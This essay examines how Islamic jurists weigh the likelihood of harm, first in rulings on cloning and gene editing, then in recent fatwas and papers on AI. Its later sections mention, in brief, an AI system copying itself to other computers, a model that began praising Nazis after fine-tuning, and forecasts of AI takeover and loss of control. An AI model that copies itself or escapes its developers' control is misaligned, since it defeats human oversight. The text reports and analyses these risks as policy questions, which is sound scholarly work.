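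The second conference, the Academy's own session in Jeddah, ended in early July with its *Human Cloning* (1997). The Academy forbade cloning people by either known method (splitting an embryo or putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose nucleus has been removed) or by any later one. It allowed cloning and genetic engineering in microbes, plants and animals if they served the public interest or prevented harm. It also asked Muslim countries to close "direct and indirect channels" through which foreign researchers might come to experiment on their people.

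The Academy held that cloning is not creation, since it starts from living cells that God made, and it did not accuse scientists of usurping God's role. It raised three kinds of objection to human cloning, not all of which would still apply if the technique became safe.

The objection from lineage would remain even with better laboratory methods. Islamic law assigns a child to a father through marriage, and the rules on inheritance and on whom people may marry depend on lineage. A man's clone would be genetically his twin, and a woman who cloned herself using her own egg would have a child with no father.

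The objection from social harm might still hold. IslamOnline's *the islamic perspective on human cloning* warns that cloning would destroy the family. This is a prediction about how people would behave. If only a few infertile couples used cloning, most families would be unaffected. A jurist who wanted to block it as a means to social breakdown would have to show that many people would choose it, or that even a few cases would do serious damage.

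The third objection is to experimenting on people. The part based on physical danger would no longer apply once researchers had good evidence of safety. But they would have to get that evidence without trying to clone humans, and animal studies could provide only some of it.

Some jurists still reject the family argument. The Shi'i jurist al-Hakeem, in *Jurisprudence of Human Cloning*, considers the scientific process itself permissible unless it involves an unlawful act, such as a forbidden look or touch. He finds nothing in Islamic law that requires people always to follow natural ways. The maxims can also support more intervention. Islamic Law Blog's *Does Islamic Law Support Human Cloning?* (2019) suggests that the removal of harm might justify altering human DNA to eliminate a disease such as cystic fibrosis.

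### Stem cells from cloned embryos

Scientists can also use the method that produced Dolly to make embryos for their stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. The aim is to treat patients, and nobody places the embryo in a womb. In 2021 the mufti's department of the Malaysian state of Selangor nevertheless forbade using stem cells from embryos made for this purpose. Shamsuddin lists the ruling as a case of blocking the means, intended to prevent exploitation and misuse.

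One such misuse is human cloning. Al-Aqeel (2009), in *Cloning, stem cell research in Islam*, warns that unchecked stem cell work could put the technique into the wrong hands. The fear is reasonable, because making a cloned embryo is the first step towards a cloned child, though someone would still have to implant the embryo and bring about a successful pregnancy. The state could forbid implantation and still allow the research. But if jurists thought that making an embryo in order to destroy it was wrong in itself, they would have a reason to ban the research that did not depend on predicting whether it would lead to a cloned child.

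The harm the ban does to patients depends on whether doctors can treat them with cells from another source, which is one of the things Ibn Ashur told jurists to consider before blocking a means. Patients lose little if adult cells work as well, but if only cells from cloned embryos would work, the department would have to weigh a patient's life against a misuse that may never happen.

### Body cells, inherited genes and enhancement

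The Academy took up genetics in 1998 and 2012 before adopting detailed rules in *Heredity, Genetic Engineering and Human Genome* (2013). The Academy welcomed mapping human genes as a collective duty because doing so helps doctors find and treat disease. But researchers must precisely assess the likely risks and benefits before any research or treatment involving a person's genome.

The Academy then distinguished gene therapy on body cells, which changes only the patient, from therapy on the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Germline therapy may also change the patient's descendants, who have no say in it.

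The Academy allows doctors to treat body cells if the treatment does no more harm than the disease, will most likely heal the patient or relieve pain, and has no alternative. Specialists with long experience must carry it out. The Academy thus applied the standard of preponderant belief to the benefit, and doctors must show that the benefit is likely. This reverses the usual burden of proof, probably because treatment interferes with a human body, which the law protects unless there is a good reason to touch it.

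An older medical rule has the same structure. Hammad quotes Ibn Abd al-Salam, who allowed a surgeon to cut off a diseased hand to save the patient's life if the patient would probably survive the operation.

The Academy cited the mixing of lineages, danger and harm when it forbade germline treatment "in its present form", a phrase that leaves room for revision. It returned to the subject in *Human Genome and Future Bioengineering* (2019), a year after news broke of the first babies born with edited genes. It would allow gene editing only if medical authorities accredited it as safe and effective, doctors used it for medical purposes, and strict rules prevented abuse.

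The 2019 resolution also confirmed the earlier one, so it is unclear whether a safe germline treatment would now be lawful. Repairing a gene in a married couple's own embryo need not involve anybody else's DNA, so the lineage objection would be weak and the decision would depend mostly on safety. In mitochondrial transfer, however, doctors use a second woman's egg to give the child healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and these mitochondria carry a little of her DNA. The Academy forbade this because it confuses kinship and may cause an incurable disease, and better evidence could remove only the second objection.

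Some writers use the maxims to rank germline editing below other treatment. An article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project argues that editing an embryo is less necessary than treating a sick patient because it does not save a life already in danger. This is a reason to fund embryo editing later, but it does not make it unlawful. In *Islamic Ethical Perspectives on Human Genome Editing* (2019), Ghaly finds that religious scholars generally favour research on the subject.

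The Academy also forbade using genes to improve healthy people, which it considered an unlawful change to God's creation. A hadith supports the distinction between treatment and enhancement. Arfaja ibn As'ad lost his nose in battle and wore a silver one until it began to smell. The Prophet told him to wear a gold one. Muslim men may not normally wear gold, but replacing a lost nose justified an exception that a wish for decoration would not.

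The line is less clear for medicine that prevents disease. A vaccine strengthens a healthy person's defences, but few people would call it an attempt to improve on creation. Hammad forbids genetic changes that strengthen the immune system in order to prolong life, but he would allow someone to copy the contents of their brain to a machine if this did not harm the brain, so he cannot be ranking these projects by how strange or far-reaching they are. A jurist concerned mainly with harm would compare their risks, while one concerned mainly with creation would ask what each project alters.

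### No harm as a principle of bioethics

In *No Harm, No Harassment*, Sachedina argues that the no-harm rule can serve as a general principle of medical ethics. He combines the duty to avoid harm with the duty to do good, which Western textbooks usually separate, because keeping people from harm often means doing something for them. In the rulings he studied, jurists almost unanimously based their reasoning on the duty not to inflict harm, and he estimates that the issue is central to almost 90% of the cases that health workers in the Muslim world face.

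He also uses the rule to limit other duties. A patient who ought to seek treatment must not do so if it would make the illness worse. Doctors must not keep a dying patient on a machine if this would only prolong the harm to the patient and the family. He holds that custom and the experience of the person harmed both help to define harm.

That flexibility is useful in medical treatment, where a patient knows better than a jurist how much pain a treatment causes, but it is a serious weakness when people disagree about whether anyone is harmed. In Sachedina's example, some jurists allow parents to choose a baby's sex if nobody is harmed, while others say the practice encourages discrimination and may harm the child. Both groups accept the no-harm rule. If custom decides between them, the answer may differ between countries, and a custom of preferring boys could be used to justify selecting them.

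Sachedina reports that most jurists object to cloning because the child would lack normal parents. But that child could not have been born in any other way, so it is hard to say that cloning left the child worse off. The objection based on lineage avoids this problem because it does not depend on comparing the child's life with a better one.

Sachedina acknowledges that jurists disagree about the rule's place in bioethics. The rule seems to work best as a requirement that a doctor who wants to do something painful or risky must explain what worse harm it prevents.

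### Use-by-use permission and AI

In biotechnology the Academy usually forbade one use of a technique, permitted others on conditions, and returned to the subject as doctors learned more. The same approach suits many uses of AI. A jurist could rule on each use of a general-purpose model without deciding whether AI as a whole is good or bad. He could let a hospital use the model to read scans once trials showed that it worked, require a bank to check the model's loan decisions, and forbid its use for fraud.

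The cloning of Dolly the sheep is the best precedent for a single technique with many uses, since the same method can copy a sheep, make stem cells or perhaps produce a child. The Academy permitted it in animals even though scientists who practise on sheep learn skills that would help them clone people. Allowing animal cloning while forbidding human cloning is workable because producing a cloned child also requires a woman's womb and medical staff, so officials have people and places to inspect before the technique is used that way.

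AI often has no such step in between. Someone can ask the same model to explain a vaccine and, a minute later, to help make a pathogen. A company that runs the model on its own computers can check who is asking and refuse some harmful requests, though it will miss others. Once the company has published the model's files, anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy and remove the safeguards. A jurist would then have to treat publication as one act and weigh all the model's likely uses together, as he would if a laboratory supplied cloned human embryos to anyone who asked.

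Permitting only particular uses also fails to prevent harm that no user intended. If a system copied itself to other computers while its developers were still testing it, a ban on using it for fraud or weapons would not help. The 2013 rule that researchers must assess risks before they begin is a better model for that danger because it covers the experiment itself. The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to genetics, since a geneticist usually knows which gene an experiment will change, while a developer may not know what a new model can do until after training it.

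### Councils that rule more slowly than AI changes

Ahmad's paper concerns AI that looks for signs of consciousness in people with severe brain injuries. Researchers using brain scans and electrical recordings have found hidden awareness in up to a quarter of patients whom doctors had diagnosed as unresponsive. Those patients are not brain-dead, but Ahmad says researchers are increasingly testing this kind of AI to confirm brain death.

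Ahmad imagines a system that reports an 87% chance that a patient's brain has irreversibly failed and a 13% chance that some activity remains. By the percentages modern teachers use, 13% is only a slight supposition. Ahmad argues that jurists could not disregard it, because doubt about whether someone is alive requires the more protective conclusion. He thinks recording the number makes it harder to declare the patient dead than when the doctor had only a vague impression.

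This is a strong argument for waiting or testing again before surgeons remove a heart. But a patient diagnosed without AI may have faced the same risk or a larger one, so it is odd that writing the risk down should change the ruling. Waiting can also deprive another patient of an organ. The rule against killing one person to save another still favours waiting, but jurists would have to decide how small the risk must be before they could ignore it.

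Ahmad notes that a North American fiqh council spent two years on its 2018 fatwa about organ donation, while AI systems can gain new medical abilities within weeks or months. A ruling on medical AI could be out of date before a council published it.

Councils have sometimes ruled faster than this suggests. The Academy forbade human cloning less than five months after the news about Dolly. But it took fifteen years to go from its 1998 session on genetics to the detailed rules of 2013, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy posted its resolution on AI in November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. A ban on something nobody has yet done needs few details. Most AI systems need conditional permission, which takes longer because jurists have to learn how people use the technology and which safeguards work.

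Ahmad says that no Islamic scholarly body has a mechanism for keeping up with AI, and he proposes permanent technical committees in regular contact with AI researchers and brain specialists. The Academy set a partial precedent in 1997, when it undertook to monitor cloning jointly with the medical organisation in Kuwait. A committee could tell jurists quickly when a diagnostic system had changed enough to need new tests. The jurists could also shorten the delay by writing the test into the ruling. For example, they could permit a system only while its error rate stays below a stated limit, so that the permission would lapse without another session if a new version exceeded it.

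## What jurists have concluded about AI with these tools

Most Muslim scholars who have written about AI start from the presumption of permissibility and then look for limits. They disagree about how much weight to give AI's benefits, and few say how likely a harm must be before it justifies a restriction.

### Lawful on six conditions

The most authoritative ruling is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a text of about a page that the Academy's council adopted in Doha in May 2025. AI was one of twelve issues at that session, according to the Academy's *Academy News Issue N57* (2025). The council had also reviewed an ethical charter that 53 countries approved in March 2025. The charter later appeared in a journal as *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), by ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational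 and cultural organisation, and SDAIA, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority.

The Academy holds that developing and using AI is lawful by default, on six conditions:

1. The purpose of its creation, its use, its funding and its outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
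5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

Because the conditions cover creation and funding, they apply to developers and investors as well as users. For example, someone who finances a deepfake service could not excuse himself by saying he never made a deepfake.

The Academy does not define benefit, harm or security, or say how likely a harm must be to count. Read strictly, the second condition could require a developer to show that a system does some good, which would undo much of the presumption of permissibility. It could also be read more loosely, as requiring only that the benefits outweigh the harms. The fifth condition is similarly unclear about which threats count. A chatbot that helps one user in a million commit a crime poses some threat to individuals, and if every such threat counted,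 hardly any general-purpose model would be lawful. But counting only probable threats would exclude a small chance of an enormous disaster.

The Academy's resolution on AI is less exact than the conditions it set for gene therapy in 2013. A company could not tell from the resolution whether it may release a particular model. A short statement of principle is still defensible for a technology that includes both spam filters and weapons, and the Academy recommended further symposiums and a study of whether AI should have legal personality.

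Shawqi Allam, a former grand mufti of Egypt, presented a more detailed paper at the session. Fazal reports that Allam ruled separately on the uses of AI in medicine, finance, industry, services and education. Allam weighed benefits against harms and discussed blocking the means in connection with online crime. The resolution contains none of his rulings on particular sectors.

### Blocking the means, case by case

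*Blocking Excuses in Dealing with Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Al-Ahidab, 2026) is the most systematic treatment of AI under the doctrine of blocking the means. Al-Ahidab, who teaches legal theory at Majmaah University in Saudi Arabia, begins with al-Shatibi's four classes of likelihood and sides with the Malikis and Hanbalis on the doctrine's authority. She then links each technology to one of the five protected interests, with honour in place of lineage.

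| Technology | Interest | Lawful when | Forbidden when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital fatwas | Religion | They come from reliable sources | Unqualified sources spread them and they often lead people into wrongdoing |
| Medical diagnosis | Life | A doctor uses the system as an aid | The doctor relies on it completely |
| Surgical robots | Life | A surgeon directs or supervises them | They work unsupervised, or people neglect their programming |
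| Assistants that do mental work | Intellect | They support the user's own thinking | The user depends on them completely, or fears that this will happen |
| Deepfakes | Honour | They serve a controlled use, such as medical training | They serve deception, blackmail or sexual abuse |
| Recommender systems | Property | They use genuine data | They mislead buyers |

She also discusses cryptocurrency, which is not a form of AI, and would forbid it where it often leads to gambling, fraud or money laundering.

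Her standard of likelihood changes from case to case. For digital fatwas, she follows Malik and asks how often such posts lead people into something forbidden, since nobody can see why a person posts one. A ban that is right in one period may therefore become unnecessary if the problem becomes rare. This is a sensible way to keep a ruling up to date, but she gives no current figures.

For recommender systems, she requires a preponderant belief that they lead to harm. Her main example is an online version of *najsh*, the practice of bidding for goods one does not want in order to push up the price, which the Prophet forbade. A shop does much the same if it labels a product its best seller when nobody has bought it. This is her most convincing ruling, though it hardly needs the principle of blocking the means, because the shop is already deceiving its customers.

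Al-Ahidab treats a user's fear of becoming dependent on mental assistants as reason enough to avoid them. This is good advice for someone who knows his own habits, but it would be far too broad as a general rule. Almost anyone could have this fear, and Al-Ahidab offers no evidence of how often users become dependent.

Against unsupervised surgical robots, she cites real accidents, including a robot that froze during an operation and a faulty tool that caused internal burns. She also argues that if human surgeons make mistakes, robots working alone will make worse ones. This does not follow, and she, like Al-Anazi on self-driving cars, does not compare the machines' record with humans'. She also attributes a ruling on surgical robots to the Academy's Doha session, but Resolution 258 does not mention robots or medicine.

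Her position on deepfakes is not entirely consistent. At one point she says it is safer to forbid the technique despite its benefits, because averting harm comes first. Yet she allows simulated patients in medical training, and her conclusions forbid only misuse. The simulations also protect real patients' privacy. The narrower ruling is easier to defend because it still permits harmless uses.

### Review before launch

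Al-Ahidab ends with six controls on AI:

1. People must use it for a lawful purpose.
2. Developers must protect privacy and personal data.
3. They must control what the system produces.
4. It must serve the five protected interests and not damage them.
5. Its workings must be transparent, and someone must be accountable for its errors.
6. Its introduction must be gradual, with a sharia review before launch.

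Many of the resulting duties fall on developers. They would have to get explicit consent before tracking people's behaviour, filter out indecent material, tell users when an answer comes from a machine, and correct errors that oversight committees find. Programmers would need training in the ethics of technology.

The sixth control, the most important for a dangerous system, would have panels of religious scholars and scientists assess major projects before release, because some harms are hard to repair once a technology has spread. This goes further than her individual rulings, which mostly tell people how to use existing products. Developers would also have to undergo inspection before anyone has shown that their product is harmful, which a government could require but a mufti could only recommend.

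She does not say what the panel would have to find before stopping a launch. She also does not describe any stages of gradual introduction, such as a trial with a few hundred users.

### Whether a machine may issue fatwas

AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a method for deciding such questions. They wrote the paper for the Yaqeen Institute, an American centre for Islamic research, and several of them have training in computing or engineering. They call the method the jurisprudence of balancing (*fiqh al-muwazanat*). It compares benefits with benefits, harms with harms, or benefits with harms, and it applies only where the law has not already forbidden the act. Scholars who use it must meet five conditions:

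1. Judge the technology by the law's objectives and maxims.
2. Establish which legal category it belongs to.
3. Understand how it works and what it does in practice.
4. Consider its long-term consequences.
5. Decide which problems have priority.

The authors acknowledge that each condition is old but that the list is modern.

Under the first condition, they state very strongly that averting harm takes priority. If an AI application has benefits but also "poses significant risks of harm", the law prevents the harm even if people lose the benefits. For example, if a program would improve children's education but might expose them to harmful content, preventing the exposure comes first. This is close to the absolute reading of the maxim, limited only by the requirement that the risks be "significant". It also fits poorly with the rest of their method, since there would be little left to balance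 if every significant risk outweighed the benefits.

Under the fourth condition, they say that blocking the means may justify restrictions even if the harms are "not immediate or certain". Most jurists would agree that certainty is unnecessary. But a harm with a 90% chance of happening and one with a 1% chance are both uncertain, and the authors do not say how likely a harm must be for the doctrine to apply. Their guidance on priorities puts definite harms ahead of speculative benefits but does not cover cases where the harm is speculative and the benefit definite.

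They test the method on AI-generated fatwas. One benefit they consider is access to guidance, since there are about 1.9 billion Muslims and too few scholars, and some people would have no guidance without AI. A model can also fit its answer to a person's school of law, search a large body of texts, and answer consistently on settled points.

As evidence of harm, they cite tests from 2024 in which legal research tools gave false information 17% to 34% of the time. They say newer models seldom invent citations but still misread the context of a case, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. Models may also absorb secular assumptions from their training data. They cannot judge a questioner's spiritual state and bypass the long study under qualified teachers that a mufti needs.

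The authors then apply the five conditions:

1. Protecting religion is the law's highest objective. Easier access to fatwas is only an improvement, while false guidance damages religion itself.
2. Repeating a settled ruling is not the same as issuing a fatwa, since even a child can read a ruling aloud from a book. Applying the law to someone's circumstances requires a qualified human.
3. Developers can change a model overnight, and they cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer.
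4. People may stop consulting scholars, so even a system that avoided major errors could lead to greater harm later.
5. A safer alternative exists, because scholars can use AI to help with their research.

The jurists conclude that AI must not issue fatwas on its own. It may pass on basic settled rulings, help scholars with research, and teach general knowledge if it carries clear warnings and scholars review its content.

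The first step is the weakest. A convert who lives far from any scholar and has to divide an inheritance needs guidance urgently, so better access is more than a convenience for her. The paper also does not compare a model's mistakes with those of the local imam she might otherwise ask. Its prediction that people will abandon scholars has some support, since printing and the internet disrupted religious authority, but it does not estimate how far this would go.

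Their argument from accountability is better. A mufti can explain how he reached a ruling, and he answers for it to God and the community. Nobody answers for a model's reasoning in that way. This argument does not depend on predicting what people will do, and it would still be a reason to require a human mufti even if models became more accurate than most scholars.

Some jurists argue against AI muftis from the classical lists of a mufti's qualifications. Al-Nawawi's list, which Fazal quotes, requires an adult Muslim of sound mind and good character. But Fazal points out that the classical authors never considered a non-human mufti. Their lists therefore reflect an assumption that muftis are human, which is weaker evidence than a ruling against machines would be.

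### What developers can control

AbuTaleb and colleagues want scholars to judge a technology from the design stage onwards, because some harms are too deeply built in to correct later. Like Al-Anazi, they place liability on people, never on the machine. They reject any comparison between an AI system and a small child or a trained dog because developers can restrict what the system does, for example by requiring human approval for important steps. In their view, harm generally occurs because companies release immature systems, often for profit, and not because the systems were impossible to restrain.

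That fairly describes a bank that installs a carelessly built credit model, but it is less convincing for the most capable systems. The paper calls large models black boxes that even their creators cannot fully explain, and a developer who does not understand a system may not know which restrictions it needs. The developer could still be at fault for releasing the system without understanding it, but the fault would then be taking an unknown risk, and the paper does not say how large a risk a developer may take.

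### Starting with the user

The theologian Abdelnour, who has posts in Oxford and at al-Azhar University in Cairo, uses some of the same tools in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025) but is more concerned with character than with rulings. He supports AI in health care, education and environmental protection on the basis of unrestricted public interest, and restricts its use on the basis of blocking the means where it could lead to privacy violations, biased decisions or manipulation.

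Abdelnour thinks Muslims should pay at least as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks. AbuTaleb and colleagues would probably forbid a tutoring program that carried a significant risk, while Abdelnour would first want to know how much good it could do. He does not say how to decide when the benefits and risks are nearly equal.

Abdelnour accepts that governments must regulate AI, but he argues that reform begins with individuals. He cites Qur'an 13:11, which says that God does not change a people's condition until they change themselves. He says users should ask what they gain from AI and what they lose. Someone who has a chatbot write everything saves time but may lose the ability to write and reason without it. Al-Shatibi taught that the law frees people from being ruled by their desires, and Abdelnour warns that systems built around users' preferences may strengthen those desires.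 He would let AI assist an imam, a teacher or a friend, but not replace them.

This approach suits harms that users can avoid by changing their habits. It does much less for people harmed by someone else's AI, since a family cannot protect itself from a biased bank, or from a criminal with a dangerous model, by using chatbots more thoughtfully. Abdelnour hopes that many people's habits will eventually influence fatwas, product design and government policy, but that would take time.

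### Whether the rulings are too rule-bound

Fazal criticises much of this literature. He studied papers and speeches from the Academy's Doha session and from a conference that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta held in August 2025. He found that the muftis treated AI as a neutral tool, focused on its uses, and judged them by weighing benefits and harms or by the law's objectives. He calls this approach positivist, meaning it reduces a fatwa to a fixed rule about what is allowed.

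In his view, the muftis ask whether an AI system's answer is correct or permissible, but too seldom ask what juristic reasoning is and why humans should do it. They also say too little about the companies and economic pressures that shape AI. A jurist who permits a free chatbot because its answers are harmless may overlook how its owner makes money from the users' data.

Fazal's sample is small, and his criticism does not apply to everyone. At the Egyptian conference, Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad asked whether Islamic law was merely a set of deductions that people could program. He also wanted fatwa councils, not technology companies, to supervise AI fatwa systems. AbuTaleb and colleagues discuss the concentration of computing power in a few American firms and the poorly paid workers who sort disturbing material for them.

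Fazal is right that a list of permitted uses can leave out how a technology changes society. But these scholars have too few rules about the likelihood of harm. An official deciding whether to approve a new model would need to know what evidence of danger is enough to reject it. Being told that fatwas are a form of ethical dialogue would help little with that, and Fazal does not offer an alternative standard.

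### How the texts compare

| Text | How likely must a harm be? | Benefits | Whom it addresses | Loss of control or mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy, Resolution 258 | No standard | AI must bring benefit | Developers, funders and users | A general ban on threats to security |
| Al-Ahidab | Al-Shatibi's classes, without figures | Weighed, but harm comes first | Users, professionals and developers | Faked videos of wars or threats between states |
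| AbuTaleb and colleagues | "Significant" or "credible", without figures | Weighed, but harm comes first | Mainly developers, institutions and scholars | Brief mentions of autonomous weapons, malicious use and human control |
| Abdelnour | No standard | At least as important as harms | Mainly users | A passing mention of autonomous weapons |
| Fazal | No standard | Criticises relying on such calculations | Jurists | Quotes a description of AI as an existential threat |

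Of the five, only Al-Ahidab gives a scale of likelihood, and she does not place every technology on it. None gives a percentage. Classical jurists did not either, but they usually dealt with familiar dangers. Words like "significant" leave more room for disagreement when the danger comes from a new AI system.

None of them analyses how people might lose control of an AI system. AbuTaleb and colleagues come closest in an appendix, where they warn that cheaper models will spread unsafe systems and help malicious users hide what they are doing. They also mention fears about human oversight of military AI, but do not apply their five conditions to any of these dangers. The faked war videos that Al-Ahidab discusses could contribute to mass harm if a government believed one and attacked. But people would still be making the decisions, and her remedy is to restrict the fakes.

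## Uncertain catastrophe against harm already present in AI

Muslim scholars who rule on AI have mostly dealt with harms that people already suffer, such as deepfakes and false fatwas. *Answering Divine Love* (2023) takes the arrival of a superintelligent machine seriously, but it discusses what would still make humans distinctive, not whether building one is permissible. A jurist judging a catastrophe that has never happened must therefore extend what earlier jurists said about wells, medicines and credit sales.

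### Harms that people already suffer

Facial recognition can harm Muslims whether or not it works well. An accurate system exposes them to the state, and AbuTaleb and colleagues cite its use in China to persecute the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) warns that such systems are likely to misidentify women who wear the hijab. Police may then mistake a woman for someone they are looking for.

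AI also helps criminals and takes work away from people. Consumer tools can imitate a particular person's voice, so a fraudster can phone a mother in her son's voice. AbuTaleb and colleagues report that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, said it would hire no new software engineers in 2025 because AI had made software development more productive.

Jurists can handle the harms AI already causes with the ordinary rules, because they can hear from victims and count errors. Some victims still have a weak claim. An engineer whom nobody hires because of AI has lost an opportunity, not a right, like a trader who loses customers to a rival. A ruler may still pay for the engineer's retraining, because public interest is sufficient justification.

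### Harms that people fear from more capable systems

Some researchers fear that people will lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's, or that someone will use one to kill on a large scale. Much of the recent evidence concerns how fast the systems are improving. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

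Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this estimate to revise the forecasts of their group, the AI Futures Project. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They think companies are not on track to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and that using a system with the wrong aims to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace.

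In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR measured progress in automating AI research. A system could excel at that and still lack the data to master other fields. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the true figure were even seven, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. Answers to a survey at OpenAI imply a figure of about 1.3.

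*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with records of real work. For an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply that AI should be able to finish tasks 33 times as long as those it finishes inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it finishes inside Google.

There is also some evidence about how AI systems behave. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention a model that began to praise Nazis in early 2025 after researchers trained it further on insecure data. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026. Both attackers and defenders could use this skill. These two facts help explain how a catastrophe might happen, though neither shows that one is coming.

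### The argument for disregarding the catastrophe

A jurist could use the classical rules to dismiss these fears:

1. A slight supposition has no legal weight.
2. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so the belief that it will do so is only a slight supposition.
3. Nobody may ban something lawful without evidence that has legal weight.

Fear of a catastrophe therefore cannot justify a ban. Jurists have long accepted the premises about slight suppositions and bans, at least as general rules. The premise about AI extends their reasoning.

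The rule about slight suppositions has exceptions, such as the traveller without water and the hunter unsure of his target, but people give up very little by following them. Even Ibn Taymiyya, who was stricter about occasional harms, made exceptions for a greater benefit, so he would have asked what people would lose by giving up AI.

The premise about AI is the weakest of the three, because the absence of past cases does not make a harm unlikely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable, and that such risks are hard to quantify. A jurist with no reason to favour either side is in even doubt, which is a stronger belief than slight supposition. But doubt of this kind does not normally displace the presumption of permissibility, so the case for a ban still fails.

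An opponent of AI would do better to offer signs that the harm is probable. A jurist can look for evidence of each step towards a catastrophe even if nobody has seen the whole sequence. For example, developers might build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, it might pursue aims they did not intend, they might be unable to stop it, and many people might die as a result. If each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 41% (0.8⁴). A jurist could have a preponderant belief in every step and still think the catastrophe less likely than not.

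The last premise applies only to bans. A ruler can require developers to report accidents or test their systems without meeting the standard for forbidding something outright.

### Whose expertise counts

A jurist cannot judge these steps alone. Fazal explains that a sound ruling requires an accurate conception of its subject, so jurists have to consult specialists. In medicine, they have relied on scientists so heavily that the scholar Mohammed Ghaly calls the scientists "co-muftis". The scientists were supposed to supply information, but they also began to influence the rulings. The same could happen with AI. An engineer who tells a jurist that a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster is giving a technical opinion. If she adds that 5% is too high, she is making a judgement about what people should risk, and the jurist need not defer to her on that.

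*AI from an Islamic Perspective* (Noordin and Zailan, 2025) relays warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the businessman Elon Musk as though they carried similar authority, but fame is a poor guide to expertise. Hinton knows how the systems work from decades of research. Hawking did not have that experience, and Musk has a commercial interest in the industry.

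Experts also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The older rulings on technology will be more useful to a jurist who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor than to one who expects machines to act independently of people.

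AbuTaleb and colleagues want Muslims to treat AI's answers as early scholars treated hadith, with the burden of proof on whoever passes the information on. They do not apply this standard to forecasts about AI, but it suits such forecasts well. METR's staff examined Anthropic's work from the inside, so their report of faster progress resembles eyewitness testimony. Their explanation for the faster progress is an inference, so Tadepalli is entitled to dispute it.

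The Qur'an has a story about checking such reports. A hoopoe tells Solomon that it has brought sure news from Sheba (27:22). Noordin and Zailan take this as a lesson about reliable data, but Solomon says he will see whether the bird is telling the truth, and sends it back with a letter (27:27–28).

Forecasters' past results also matter. According to Williams, in 2022 a group with a record of accurate predictions gave AI a 2.3% chance of scoring gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. One miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But Williams thinks the people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate about AI's abilities.

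Even Lifland and colleagues were surprised in 2026 by the acceleration they now infer. Less than three months before their update, their most aggressive forecast gave it less than a 4% chance. This is a reason to distrust precise figures from either side. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he says sceptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

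A jurist could reasonably form a preponderant belief that AI will soon be much more capable, but a preponderant belief that it will cause a catastrophe is harder to justify. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz, who also wants more time for safety work, considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027. Jurists would classify an unlikely harm as a slight supposition, however well informed the judgement behind it.

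### The argument for acting without proof

The main juristic support for acting anyway is al-Burhani's remark about dangerous outcomes. But Shamsuddin reports that al-Burhani's conditions for blocking an act include certainty, or a strong probability, that it will lead to something forbidden. If that condition always applies, a 5% chance cannot justify a ban, however dangerous the outcome. Someone who wants to stop frontier AI on such odds has to argue that extreme danger can make up for low probability, which goes beyond what al-Burhani clearly says.

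The test that Shamsuddin reports from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995) compares only the harm's severity with the act's benefit, so it does not settle how likely the harm must be.

Another argument is that a public harm nobody can undo outranks a private benefit. The Mecelle makes individuals bear a private harm to avert a public one, and AbuTaleb and colleagues give priority to AI problems that are severe or affect whole communities. Unlike a developer who loses a year's profits, the victims of a catastrophe cannot recover. But jurists usually ranked harms they expected to happen. Placing a possible public harm above a private harm that is certain extends their reasoning, and is harder to defend if the public would also lose something, such as a better medical system.

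The case for small precautions is stronger. Shamsuddin reports that in 2016 the mufti's department of the Malaysian state of Kelantan applied blocking the means to the Zika virus, recommending cleanliness, mosquito repellent and window screens. A family could sensibly put up a screen even if its members didn't expect to catch Zika. In 2020 the mufti of Singapore relied on the same doctrine to support precautions against Covid-19.

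These rulings and the Prophet's instruction to carry arrows by their heads fit a general principle that precautions imposing little burden need less proof than bans. The rulings do not state that principle, so it too is an extension, though a modest one. Reporting accidents and testing a model before release are fairly close to the window screen. Halting all frontier training would require much more evidence because it is much more burdensome.

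### Whether this brings in expected value

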